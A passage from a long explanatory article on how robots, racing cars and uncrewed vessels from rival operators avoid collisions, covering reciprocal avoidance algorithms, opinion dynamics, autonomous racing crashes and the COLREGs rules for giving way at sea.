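| ½ | ½ | 0, 0, 0 | Settled at once |
| ½ | ¼ | 0.1, 0.025, 0.006 | A does two-thirds of the avoiding |
| ½ | 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | A does all of it |
| ¼ | ¼ | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | Even split, but slow |
| ¾ | ¾ | −0.2, 0.1, −0.05 | Wobble that dies out |
| 1 | 1 | −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 | Endless oscillation |

B's operator reduces its robots' detour from 0.2 to about 0.13 metres per second by cutting their share from a half to a quarter. If it cuts their share to zero, they can pass every robot that keeps the rule without a detour. A's operator has the same temptation, so this is the game of chicken from the first section, except that an operator can now choose any degree of boldness instead of just advancing or waiting.

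Ordinary tuning could also lead an operator's robots to do less than their share of the avoiding. The penalty in the 2008 program contains a weight for the danger of collision, and van den Berg and colleagues suggest varying it between robots to represent "differences in aggressiveness and sluggishness". A company that tuned its delivery robots for speed might lower the weight without intending to exploit anyone.

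### Experiments with a machine that does not yield

Van den Berg and colleagues simulated one machine that never gives way, a car driving along a street that eleven agents were crossing. Agents that could not cross in front of it waited. The programmers had marked the car as a passive obstacle, so the agents did all the avoiding themselves from the start. The simulation shows that robots can cope with a machine that they know won't give way. It doesn't test a robot that wrongly expects the other machine to do its share.

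Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, tested a partner that does not give way on real hardware. They placed two industrial arms on opposite sides of a table with a small grid in the middle. Their controller calculates the forces from imaginary springs, one pulling the arm toward its goal and others pushing it away from obstacles, and moves the arm as those forces would, without planning a path.

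One arm tried to hold its position over the centre of the grid while the other placed blocks there. The second arm had no avoidance springs, and its goal spring could pull with up to 20 newtons, compared with 10 for the first. The arms exchanged no messages, but the first retreated whenever the second approached and returned afterwards. Their grippers never came closer than 16.6 centimetres.

An avoidance spring pushes an arm away harder as the other arm approaches, whether or not the other arm is helping. It has no factor of ½ that leaves half the correction to the other arm, so the first arm never waited for a correction that didn't come. The second arm could take the centre of the grid whenever it needed to. This did little harm to the first arm, which only had to hold a position, but an arm with its own blocks to deliver would have lost time at every visit.

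### Two arms at rest

Two arms that avoid each other can get stuck when both have work to do. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the two arms carried blocks along straight lines that crossed. Shortly after 25 seconds, both stopped near the crossing because the pull towards each goal exactly balanced the push away from the other arm. After 150 seconds, neither had moved on, although each was free to back off.

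This stand-off was a stable balance, so a little noise or slight differences between the arms would not end it. If something nudges an arm forward, the push from the other arm grows and returns it, and if something nudges it back, the goal spring pulls it forward again.

The researchers then added a detector and a priority rule. The detector adds up the strengths of all the forces on an arm and subtracts the strength of their combined effect. The result is zero if every force points the same way, and 20 newtons if two 10-newton forces oppose each other exactly. Above a threshold of 4 newtons, the controller counts the arm as stalled, and the arms negotiate priority. The winner heads straight for its goal and stops avoiding the other robot, though it still avoids people. The loser drops its goal and only keeps clear. In the run the researchers describe, the controller detected a stall at 10.87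 seconds and cleared it by 10.95.

An arm has a claim to go first if it is within 6 centimetres of its target, or if it is gripping or releasing a block close to another arm. Otherwise the program chooses at random, with odds that favour whichever arm has had priority less often. This is fair and quick for arms in one laboratory. Between rival companies, however, each arm would have to report its distance and how often it has had priority, and an operator could gain by misreporting either.

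The paper's headline result is that the probability of getting stuck falls from as much as 61.2% to zero, but the 61.2% is a geometric estimate. It is how often the straight paths of three robots would cross, assuming that every crossing ends in a stall. For two robots, the estimate is 28.4%. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often arms stall without the priority rule. With the rule in place, they saw every stall resolved, in tests with up to two real robots and four simulated ones.

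### Breaking a tie without a referee

Opinion dynamics can break a tie without any negotiation. It is a family of equations that researchers first used to model how people influence one another's views. Each robot keeps a number, its opinion, about a choice with two answers. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, explain it with two robots that stand between two charging bays, each with room for one. A positive opinion means the left bay and a negative one the right. The first robot changes its opinion z₁ at the rate

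−3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂)),

where z₂ is the second robot's opinion. The second robot uses the same formula with z₁ and z₂ swapped. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. The first term draws the opinion back towards zero, and the second amplifies any difference between the robots.

If both opinions are exactly zero, nothing changes. But subtracting one equation from the other shows that a small difference grows at 15 times its own size per unit of time. Sensor noise could easily cause a difference of 0.001, which would reach 1 after roughly half a unit. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, and the robots go to different bays. Noise could not free the two arms because their balance was stable, but these equations are designed to make the undecided state unstable. The tie would persist if the factor in front of tanh, called attention, were below 0.5. In the example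 it is 3.

The robots can infer each other's opinions without transmitting them. In Qi and colleagues' vehicle simulations, each vehicle compares the other's observed velocity with the manoeuvres that would make sense for the other vehicle, and infers its opinion from the best match.

### When only one side runs it

In open space, a robot can avoid a collision even if the other party does not turn. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) analyses a robot facing a person who walks straight at it. While the robot's opinion about which way to turn is small, it grows at the rate −d + αu, where d is the strength of the pull back to zero, α is the strength with which the opinion reinforces itself, and u is the robot's attention. Once u exceeds d/α, the robot cannot remain undecided and has to turn left or right. Either direction works if there is room on both sides.

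A passage wide enough for only one robot is harder, because the two robots must take opposite roles and each has to infer the other's intention correctly. For a robot that can't do this, Alghamdi and Park set the weight of the other robot's opinion to zero. The robot can still choose a role, but if both robots did this and neither had a bias, they would choose the same role half the time.

Qi and colleagues tested in simulation how well the reading works. Two vehicles met in a narrow corridor with a side bay, where either could pull in to let the other pass. In solution A the first vehicle pulls in, and in solution B the second does. Some vehicles were committed to one solution, some gave priority to whichever vehicle was closer to the contested stretch, and some used opinion dynamics. Each pairing ran 100 times, with the following success rates.

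| First vehicle | Second: fixed on A | Second: fixed on B | Second: closer goes first | Second: opinion dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed on A** | 100% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| **Fixed on B** | 0% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| **Closer goes first** | 48% | 51% | 76% | 100% |
| **Opinion dynamics** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The priority rule failed in about a quarter of runs even when both vehicles used it. When they were almost equally close, noise and delay could cause them to compute different answers about which was closer. Opinion dynamics succeeded in every pairing, even when only one vehicle ran it. With 100 successes in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

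Two further simulations support the same conclusion. In the first, a car merged safely from a ramp in all 100 trials against vehicles that held a random fixed speed. In the second, two robot arms had to sort cubes across one table. They finished in 3 of 20 trials with no coupling between them, in 11 when one arm always had priority, and in all 20 with opinion dynamics. Fixed priority wasted motion, and if the leading arm was delayed, the other kept waiting for it, which could stall the whole task.

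So one side's effort can be enough in a narrow passage too, but only under favorable conditions. Qi and colleagues excluded hostile opponents, and every opponent was willing to accept at least one of the two solutions. Each vehicle knew the other's destination. The theory also requires both vehicles to share a list of acceptable solutions, which the researchers compare to the conventions that drivers learn from experience. Two competing companies might have no such list. The theory covers only two vehicles and choices between two options. A simulation with ten vehicles went well, but it assumed that each met at most one other at a time, which would exclude the three-way jam in Austin.

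Choosing suitable parameters for real applications is also an open problem, according to *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2023), which combines these equations with game theory.

The success rates also don't show which vehicle had to pull in. Two vehicles committed to different solutions failed every time, but a vehicle committed to one solution always got it when the other used opinion dynamics. If the committed vehicle is set to drive straight through, the vehicle using opinion dynamics pulls into the bay every time. An operator that knew its rivals used opinion dynamics would do best to program its own vehicles never to pull in, at least until a second operator did the same.

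*AVOCADO* (2024) applies opinion dynamics to the reciprocity assumption. The robot forms an opinion about whether, and how much, the other machine is cooperating, while a velocity-obstacle program handles the avoidance. In the earlier example, a robot that expected B to change by 0.2 and saw no change could make the whole remaining correction at the next step instead of half of it. That makes a collision less likely, but it also lets B pass sooner without doing its share. Better estimates of the other robot's behaviour can protect an operator's machines from damage, but they don't give the other operator any reason to change that behaviour.

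## Racing cars built by rival teams

University teams now race full-size driverless cars, each running software that its own team wrote, and nobody expects a rival to make room out of goodwill. Race organisers decide how much of the contest to leave to that software. The Indy Autonomous Challenge, an American series, leaves very little to it in its passing competition, while the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) leaves much more. Cars have collided in each of A2RL's three seasons.

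### Passing with assigned roles

The passing competition is a knockout tournament in which two cars at a time share an oval track. In the rules for the Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Autonomous Challenge @ CES*, held at Las Vegas Motor Speedway, one car is the defender and the other the attacker. The defender must stay on the inner half of the track and hold a set speed to within 5%, so it can't block. The attacker has to overtake, open a gap of 30 metres and then cross into the inner lane. Throughout, the attacker must stay at least 2 metres to the side of the defender, or 30 metres away if the two cars' lines intersect. The attacker bears the main responsibility for keeping these distances.

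The cars then swap roles, and the other tries to pass at the same speed. If both succeed, the speed goes up, for example from 80 mph (129 km/h) to 100, 115 and 125. If only one succeeds, it wins the match. If neither does, the match is a tie and the team with the better qualifying time advances. Below 130 mph, the attacker must complete the pass within a marked zone, while at higher speeds it gets a full lap.

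These rules remove the game of chicken, because the two cars never have a claim to the same lane at the same moment. The attacker knows the other car's lane and speed in advance, and the teams compete over who can still control a car at the highest speed. Officials decide when an attempt may begin and signal it to both cars with a digital flag. A plain green flag forbids passing, while a "waving green" one allows it. If a crash disables one car, the other advances unless the race director finds it at fault, so a team can't expect to win by ramming its opponent. The passage game in the first section had no outside penalty of this kind.

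Even these roles were open to dispute. A later version of the rules, the *IAC Passing Competition Rules* (2022), lists "additional right-of-way clarifications" among its October 2022 changes.

Motorsport Week (2022) called the passes in Las Vegas in January 2022 the first by autonomous vehicles on a high-speed track. PoliMOVE, from the Politecnico di Milano, won the final when the Technical University of Munich's car lost control and spun after being passed. One car also hit the barriers that day. At Indianapolis in September 2024, PoliMOVE's joint team with Michigan State University completed a pass at 180 mph (290 km/h), which the Indy Autonomous Challenge (2024) announced as a record. The driving is still simple, and *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), by a team that competes in the series, describes it as far from challenging human racing drivers.

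### Open racing in Abu Dhabi

Eight teams entered the first A2RL event, held in April 2024 at the Formula 1 circuit in Abu Dhabi. The organisers supplied the cars and the teams wrote the software. The four fastest teams met in a final with seven laps of free racing. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), the TUM team's account of how it won, gives the rules.

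The right of way depends on whether the car behind is attempting to overtake. Until it does, the leading car may follow its preferred line. An attempt starts when the car behind crosses set thresholds for how far behind and how far to the side it is. The leader doesn't have to open a gap, but it must leave any space that was there when the attempt began. This rule is harder to apply than a fixed role because both cars have to agree that an attempt has started, and each measures the distances with its own sensors.

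TUM wrote the rule into its prediction software, which forecasts one path for each rival and assumes that the rival is trying to drive the fastest lap. If a rival is 40% of the way from the ideal line to the edge of the track, the forecast keeps it at 40% for the next few seconds. TUM's car ignores a rival directly behind it until that rival is close and far enough to one side. The planner then generates many possible paths for the next four seconds and scores them, much as a robotaxi's planner does.

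In a two-car event before the final, TUM's software predicted that the car ahead would aim for the inside of a corner, and planned to follow it through the next two turns. The other car braked earlier than predicted and the two crashed. The team then simulated many overtaking situations with different settings to avoid a repeat in the final. Its car started the final in third place and won with a pass on the inside of turn 5.

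TUM won again in the November 2025 final, a 20-lap race between six cars (Wilde, 2025, *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing*). The Italian team Unimore had overtaken TUM early and was leading when its car hit a slower one from Constructor University in the middle of a corner, according to *TUM Retains A2RL Crown After Backmarker Collision Reshapes Yas Marina Final*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Officials stopped the race with a red flag. The summary doesn't explain why the Constructor car was slowing down.

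### The crash at Imola

A2RL held its first race outside Abu Dhabi on September 5, 2026, at Imola in Italy, with five cars and 12 laps. TUM's car dropped out before the start with a brake problem. Unimore led, and PoliMOVE stayed within a second of it from the start. Late in the race Unimore's car stopped abruptly and PoliMOVE's hit it from behind, which put both out. Kinetiz, a team from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, won by almost 11 seconds, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026).

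A2RL (2026) attributed the stop to a "technical issue". Motorsport.com's *A2RL's first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* reports that a sensor failure left the leading car effectively blind, that its safety software stopped it quickly, and that the PoliMOVE car was too close to swerve around it.

Stopping is a sensible response for a blind car that is alone on the track. With a rival close behind, it can cause a crash. The following-distance formula from the section on Austin shows how large a gap would have been safe. Suppose both cars travel at 70 metres per second, about the top speed in the race, and the rear car responds in 0.2 seconds without accelerating first. If both brake at 20 metres per second squared, a gap of 14 metres is enough. If the rear car manages only 15, perhaps because it is in a corner and needs some of its grip for steering, the safe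 gap grows to

70 × 0.2 + 70² / (2 × 15) − 70² / (2 × 20) ≈ 55 metres,

or about 0.8 seconds of driving. A car that always kept this distance would find it very hard to overtake anyone. Racing teams therefore accept that a sudden stop ahead may end in a collision, which a robotaxi company can't do with passengers aboard.

All three A2RL collisions began when one car slowed down and a car behind failed to adapt in time. None came from two cars competing for the same piece of track, although A2RL's rules allow much more of that than the Indy series does.

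### Predicting a rival that is also predicting

TUM's software predicts the rival's path and then chooses its own, without accounting for how the rival may change its plan in response. *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018) accounts for this with a method called iterated best response. Each drone tries to be as far ahead of the other as possible a short time later, and the drones don't share their plans.

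One drone's computer starts with a guess at the rival's path. It finds its own fastest path that stays on the track and keeps a safe distance from the rival's. It then works out the rival's best path, given the one it has just chosen for itself. It uses this new prediction to improve its own path, and repeats these steps until neither path changes much. The drone flies the first part of its path, and the computer starts again from the new positions, 20 times a second.

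Spica and colleagues prove that if the calculation converges, the two paths meet conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for an equilibrium. They found that it does converge in practice.

This procedure alone gives the leader no reason to block. It treats the rival's path as fixed when it optimises the leader's path, so the leader can gain only by flying faster. The researchers therefore added a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much progress the rival would lose if the leader moved slightly into its way.

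In an invented example of the effect, a faster drone is trying to pass a slower one and has room only on the left. It must keep 1 metre to the side of the leader, and for simplicity, only the follower is responsible for this distance. The follower loses 0.1x² metres of progress by moving x metres sideways. The leader can also move left, by y metres, but it has less time to do so and loses 0.2y² metres.

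Without the extra estimate, the leader stays where it is (y = 0) and the follower passes after moving 1 metre sideways. With it, the computer calculates that each further metre the leader shifts would cost the follower about 0.2(1 + y) metres. The leader compares this with its own loss, and its best new shift is

new y = ½(1 + old y).

| Round | Leader's shift | Follower's sideways move | Leader's net gain from blocking |
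|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m | 1 m | 0 cm |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 7.5 cm |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 1.75 m | 9.4 cm |
| 3 | 0.875 m | 1.875 m | 9.8 cm |
| Limit | 1 m | 2 m | 10 cm |

The leader ends up a metre to the left, giving up 20 centimetres of its own progress so that the follower loses an extra 30. No one programmed it to block, and Spica and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on car racing, in which the researchers had to write blocking into the objective by hand.

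### When the model of the rival is wrong

The leader's calculation depends on knowing how much ground the follower loses in a detour. If the follower is more agile than expected and loses only 0.02x² metres, the same block sets it back just an extra 6 centimetres. The leader still loses 20 centimetres, so it would have done better to stay on its line.

A more dangerous mistake is to expect the follower to move aside when it won't. Spica and colleagues assume that both drones know each other's goals and limits, and that both react to avoid a collision. If the follower keeps to its original path, 1 metre to the left, the leader's shift puts the leader directly in its way. ORCA has a similar weakness, since it also relies on the other machine to do its share of the avoiding. Replanning 20 times a second helps if the error shows up early, but it helps less when the error is in the predicted braking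 point, as in TUM's crash, because the car behind can't detect the error until the car ahead has started to brake.

Spica and colleagues report that their planner competed effectively against several other strategies in many simulated races. They also flew two real quadrotors around an indoor circular course, where each used its own camera to estimate the other's position. The flights show that the method runs fast enough on real machines, but not how the planner would do against a rival team's secret software, since the researchers chose the opponents.

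Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry (2024) try to avoid the repeated exchange in *α-RACER* by using a near-potential function, a single quantity that rises by roughly the amount any one car gains when it improves its own plan. Plans that give this function a high value are close to an equilibrium.

### How Gran Turismo Sophy learned to race cleanly

Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that races in a PlayStation driving game, learned to drive before the race instead of calculating responses to other cars during it. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. Peter Wurman and colleagues described the training in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022).

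The program earned reward for progress along the track and for overtaking. It lost reward for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars. The collision penalties were the hardest part to design, because racing etiquette is important but vague, and even human stewards disagree about who caused a crash. The program learns to push rivals off the road if the penalties are too small, and to back off whenever a rival comes close if they are too large. The researchers also had it practise particular situations, such as passing in another car's slipstream, against a variety of opponents.

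In July 2021 a team of Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best Gran Turismo players by 86 points to 70. After more work on the training, it won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

Sony released a version of Sophy to ordinary players in *Gran Turismo 7* in 2023. The original program received the exact positions of other cars from the game, information no real car has. Hojoon Lee and colleagues removed this advantage in *Champion-Level Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025). Their program races using only the view from its own car and onboard sensor data, and it consistently beat the game's built-in drivers. Both results come from simulation, where crashes do no damage and a program can practise thousands of times.

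In a league of rival teams, each team would set its own collision penalty. A team might gain by setting its penalty slightly lower than its rivals do, as with the shares in ORCA, so stewards would have to punish contact heavily enough to remove that advantage.

### What the racetrack adds

Of the three protections in these races, the fixed roles probably do the most to prevent collisions, because they let the attacker know where the defender will be. The evidence is weak because the races with and without fixed roles differ in other ways too. The Indy passing matches involve two cars on an oval, while A2RL races involve up to six on a circuit with sharp turns. Running the same cars on the same track with and without assigned roles would settle the question.

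During an A2RL race, teams can't send their cars any commands, but every car must obey flags from race control, whose officials can limit its speed, ban overtaking or order it into the pits. These flags are prescriptive messages in the SAE scheme described earlier. The three companies in Austin had no shared authority that could direct all their cars. Officials can use flags to deal with the aftermath of a failure and prevent a second crash, but at Imola the cars were too close for an official to step in.

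The closed track mostly makes collisions less harmful, because no one sits in the cars and no pedestrians cross in front of them. It also makes rivals easier to predict, because every team knows the circuit and that the others want to get around it as fast as possible. Before the 2024 event, TUM practised passes with other teams' cars at gradually increasing speeds. A Waymo that meets a Zoox on a side street has no information about where the Zoox is going, and the two companies have no shared test days.

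Unimore's car could have broadcast a warning when its sensor failed. Its software must have registered the failure, since the software triggered the stop. With the warning, PoliMOVE's car could have started braking before its own sensors detected the change in speed. At 70 metres per second, a car travels 7 metres in a tenth of a second. Such a warning would be simple to add, would need neither a closed track nor fixed roles, and would have revealed nothing about Unimore's tactics.

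## Uncrewed vessels and the rules for giving way at sea

When two vessels meet at sea, each works out whether to give way from their positions and headings, using the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). No official assigns the roles, as officials did for the defending and attacking cars in the Indy passing matches. Governments agreed the COLREGs in 1972 and wrote them for human crews. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* reproduces the text, which covers all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can use. Its definition of a vessel does not mention a crew, so uncrewed boats are not exempt.

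### Roles from geometry

Starboard is the right-hand side of a vessel for someone facing forward, port is the left-hand side, and the beam is the direction straight out to either side. Three rules cover encounters between two power-driven vessels in sight of each other.

| Encounter | How a vessel recognises it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One vessel comes up on the other from more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam | The overtaking vessel keeps clear |
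| Head-on (Rule 14) | The two meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both turn to starboard |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | Their paths cross at some other angle | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear |

The overtaking rule overrides the other two. The head-on rule fixes the side on which two vessels pass, so they can't fall into the endless dodging described in the first section. Under a separate rule that ranks vessels by type, a power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of a sailing vessel, a vessel engaged in fishing, and any vessel that can't manoeuvre normally.

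### Why holding course is a duty

The vessel that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. The other is the stand-on vessel, which Rule 17 requires to keep its course and speed.

The give-way vessel needs the other vessel to keep its course and speed because it plans its turn around a forecast of where that vessel will be. Suppose it aims to pass 300 metres behind a ship that is moving at 10 metres per second and will cross its path in five minutes. If that ship slows by 1 metre per second to help, it will be 300 metres short of its expected position, and the clearance will be gone.

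The give-way vessel makes the whole correction and the stand-on vessel makes none, so the shares used in the avoidance algorithms add up to 1 without either operator knowing the other's settings. Both operators gain from a rule that names who has right of way, as in the passage game. Under the COLREGs, a vessel must also change course or speed by enough for the other vessel to notice, and should avoid a succession of small changes. An ORCA robot makes a succession of small changes when the other robot doesn't move.

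Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel may act as soon as it is apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. The permission to act comes somewhat earlier than under the previous rules (U.S. Coast Guard, 1973). In a crossing, the stand-on vessel should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side, because the give-way vessel will probably turn to starboard to pass behind it and the two turns would bring them together.

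A programmer has to put numbers on words such as "early" and "apparent". *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard quantitative definition. One company's give-way program might start its turn six minutes before the predicted collision. If another company's stand-on program responds at eight minutes because the other vessel has not yet turned, both vessels manoeuvre, although each program follows a defensible reading of the rules. Some researchers translate the vague terms into fuzzy logic, which grades a distance as more or less safe on a scale from 0 to 1, but two companies could define that scale differently.

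### A bearing of 112 or 113 degrees

A relative bearing is the direction of another vessel, measured clockwise from one's own bow. Straight out to starboard is 90 degrees, and the boundary between crossing and overtaking is 22.5 degrees further aft, at 112.5 degrees.

Suppose vessel B comes up on vessel A from behind, on A's starboard side. If B is at a relative bearing of 112 degrees from A, the two are crossing, and A must give way because B is on its starboard side. At 113 degrees, B is overtaking and must give way instead. If the vessels measure the angle differently, they may disagree about which of them must give way.

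| A's measurement | B's measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 112° | 112° | A gives way, B holds course |
| 113° | 113° | B gives way, A holds course |
| 113° | 112° | Both hold course |
| 112° | 113° | Both give way |

Uncertainty about whether a vessel is crossing or overtaking another causes a problem only when it approaches from the other's starboard side, because a vessel approaching from the port side must give way in either case.

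Both vessels need A's heading to calculate this angle, and B has to estimate it from outside. Professional Mariner's *Danger lurks to starboard II* lists reasons human watchkeepers misjudge a heading, such as the ship swinging from side to side in waves. A program that infers the heading from A's radar track can also get it wrong, because a current can push a ship sideways. In a cross-current of 1 knot, a ship making 12 knots through the water moves almost 5 degrees off its heading.

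Under the COLREGs, a vessel in any doubt as to whether it is overtaking must assume that it is and give way, so the burden falls on B. To follow this rule, B's program needs a margin. Suppose both vessels measure the bearing with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 degree. If both compare their measurement with 112.5 degrees, both hold course in 25% of encounters when the true bearing is 112.5 degrees. If B instead treats any measurement of 109.5 degrees or more as overtaking, the chance that both hold course is at most 0.5%, whatever the true bearing.

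The drawback is that both vessels now often give way, in about 87% of encounters at a true bearing of 111 degrees. That is better than both holding course, but two uncoordinated turns can still conflict. The margin also has to match the real error, and the 5-degree error caused by the current would use up all of it.

### When an encounter begins

Even vessels that agree on the bearing may disagree about their roles, because the roles depend on when the encounter began. Under Rule 13, an overtaking vessel that draws level does not become a crossing vessel and must keep clear until it is well past.

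Professional Mariner recounts a collision between two crewed ships whose officers disagreed about which ship had to give way. Ship A was steering 341 degrees at 12 knots, and ship B was reportedly on 331 degrees at 14.5 knots. A's lookout first saw B three miles off, about 30 degrees behind the starboard beam. A's officers believed that B was overtaking, so they held course. B's officers believed that the ships were crossing and that A had to give way. The ships collided 73 minutes after the first sighting.

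An English judge ruled that the ships were crossing because, in his view, there was no risk of collision at the first sighting, and by the time a risk arose, B was level with A and a mile away. He held A liable for 75% of the damage. The appeal court held that the overtaking rule had applied earlier, because B was already "coming up with" A, and reversed his division of the damage.

Two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same encounter, and two programs could do the same, especially if the vessels' sensors have different ranges. A vessel that detects another at three miles may classify the other vessel as overtaking. If the other vessel detects the first only at one mile, when the two are level, its program may classify the encounter as a crossing. A court can also make the owner of a vessel that failed to give way pay damages, which is the kind of outside penalty that the passage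 game lacked.

Rules 11 to 18, which assign the give-way and stand-on roles, apply only to vessels that can see each other. In fog or other restricted visibility, a vessel that detects another by radar alone has no right to stand on, and must take avoiding action if a close encounter is developing. Two uncrewed vessels with different cameras might therefore disagree about whether either of them is a stand-on vessel.

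### Three vessels, and duties that clash

The COLREGs define the duties of giving way and holding course for pairs of vessels. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) shows how these duties clash when a third vessel appears. In its example, one ship is overtaking a vessel while another crosses from that vessel's starboard side. The vessel being overtaken must hold its course for the first ship and turn to starboard for the second.

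When three vessels converge from the corners of a triangle, each has conflicting duties. It must give way to the vessel on its starboard side and hold course for the one on its port side. The rules put avoiding immediate danger above strict compliance, but they don't rank either duty above the other.

Lercher and colleagues build a game from this incomplete ranking. Each vessel has a finite set of possible paths, and each path gets separate scores for collision, giving way and holding course with respect to every other vessel. Collision scores rank highest, and the other two kinds are not ranked against each other. One path is at least as good as another if, for every score on which it is worse, it is better on a higher-ranked score. The program then searches for combinations of paths that are equilibria.

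The researchers simulated seven encounters between two to four vessels, and none ended in a collision. In the triangle encounter, all three vessels turned to starboard. Each broke its duty to hold course, but it would have given way less well on any path that met that duty. The vessels did better than the four cars in the first section, which all waited for the car on their right.

The triangle had 102 equilibria that the law allowed, and 17 once each vessel also preferred a short, fast route to its destination, so the vessels still had to agree on one. Lercher and colleagues tested two ways of doing this without any operator disclosing its private preferences. In the first, every vessel broadcasts all the combinations of paths it finds acceptable, and the vessels choose the best combination that all of them proposed. This took 159 messages in the triangle. In the second, the vessels pass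 around a single plan, and each revises its own path until none makes a change. This took about 11 messages, but it can settle on a worse combination.

This lets operators with different priorities coordinate if they share a protocol, a message channel and a formula for the best combination. In the simulations, each vessel also committed to its whole path before the encounter began, which real traffic doesn't allow.

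Other tests included a vessel that ignored the rules and headed straight for its goal at full speed while the others responded legally. A check using only public information identified the offender in three of four cases. In the fourth, the vessel was required to hold course for both of the others, so not turning was legal. The check gives a court or regulator useful evidence, but it doesn't make the offending vessel turn.

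### How rule-following planners do in tests

Planners can do very well against simple traffic. In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), a trained program behaved correctly in all 100 runs each of head-on encounters, crossings from starboard and crossings from port. According to the paper, this doesn't guarantee correct behavior in more complex situations. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) simulated other ships that always moved in straight lines. Such a ship behaves correctly as the stand-on vessel, but it never gives way when it should, and it breaks the rules in a head-on meeting.

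Assuming that the other vessel will keep going straight can also do harm when both vessels have rule-following software. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on simulated Amsterdam canals, with 100 head-on runs for each of three planners. The first predicts that the other vessel will hold its course and speed. The second, an interaction-aware version of the first, plans a path for both vessels together, checks the rules for both, and carries out only its own part. The third is an older planner that was designed to follow the rules.

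| Planner on both vessels | Successes | Deadlocks | Collisions | Rule violations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction-aware, no messages | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasts a constant course | 92 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
| Older rule-following planner | 52 | 37 | 11 | 4 |

With the constant-course forecast, both vessels turned left in a quarter of the runs, although the rules require both to turn right. In most crossings, the vessel with the right of way slowed down and the give-way vessel crossed in front of it. Trevisan and colleagues blame the deadlocks on the way the older planner treats the rules, as a force that pushes vessels apart, and on its crude map of the free water. The two robot arms in the earlier section got stuck in a similar way.

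With four vessels, 18 of 60 runs using the constant-course forecast ended in a deadlock or a collision. The interaction-aware planners had no deadlocks or collisions in 780 runs overall. Two scaled boats running the planner also completed 20 outdoor encounters without a collision or a violation.

Every vessel in a run used the same planner, and each assumed that the others were optimising for the same objectives. Another company's boat might not satisfy this reciprocity assumption. The constant-course results show the danger of a wrong forecast, but they come from two vessels running the same program.

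*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) offers a partial substitute by simulating a vessel that follows the COLREGs, so engineers can test their planners against it. Its tanker followed the crossing rule in 98% of cases and all the rules together in 92%, after the researchers allowed 15 more seconds for manoeuvres. The remaining collisions happened when the other vessel did not react as the rules require. None of these experiments paired programs written independently by two companies, although that would be the most informative test for mixed traffic.

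### Two drone boats off California

Uncrewed boats from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, collided in July 2025 during a US Navy test off California. Reuters obtained videos of the accident and reported it that August. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the drifting boat as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a BlackSea GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), based on their appearance.

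A stalled boat fits the COLREGs' definition of a vessel "not under command", one that can't manoeuvre as the rules require. A power-driven vessel has to keep out of its way, so it was clear which boat had to move. The two boats weren't competing for space. The accident resembles the crash at Imola, where a car stopped and the one behind failed to avoid it.

The Navy was overseeing both boats, so their operators could talk to each other. People at the test knew that one boat had stalled, but the other still ran into it. A source told Reuters that the accident involved both software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. After the accident, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. The Navy and both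 boatbuilders declined to comment, and neither news report establishes whether the moving boat detected the other.

The same source gave a similar explanation for an accident on June 23, when a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. According to The Maritime Executive, someone had mistakenly sent the BlackSea boat a command that started its engine. The support boat's captain fell into the water but was unhurt.

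The US Coast Guard's findings of January 2026 concern a test vessel with disabled collision avoidance. A stand-on vessel can't tell from a distance that such a system is off, so it would find out only when the other vessel didn't turn as expected. It would then have to rely on Rule 17's permission to act alone.

### A code for autonomous ships

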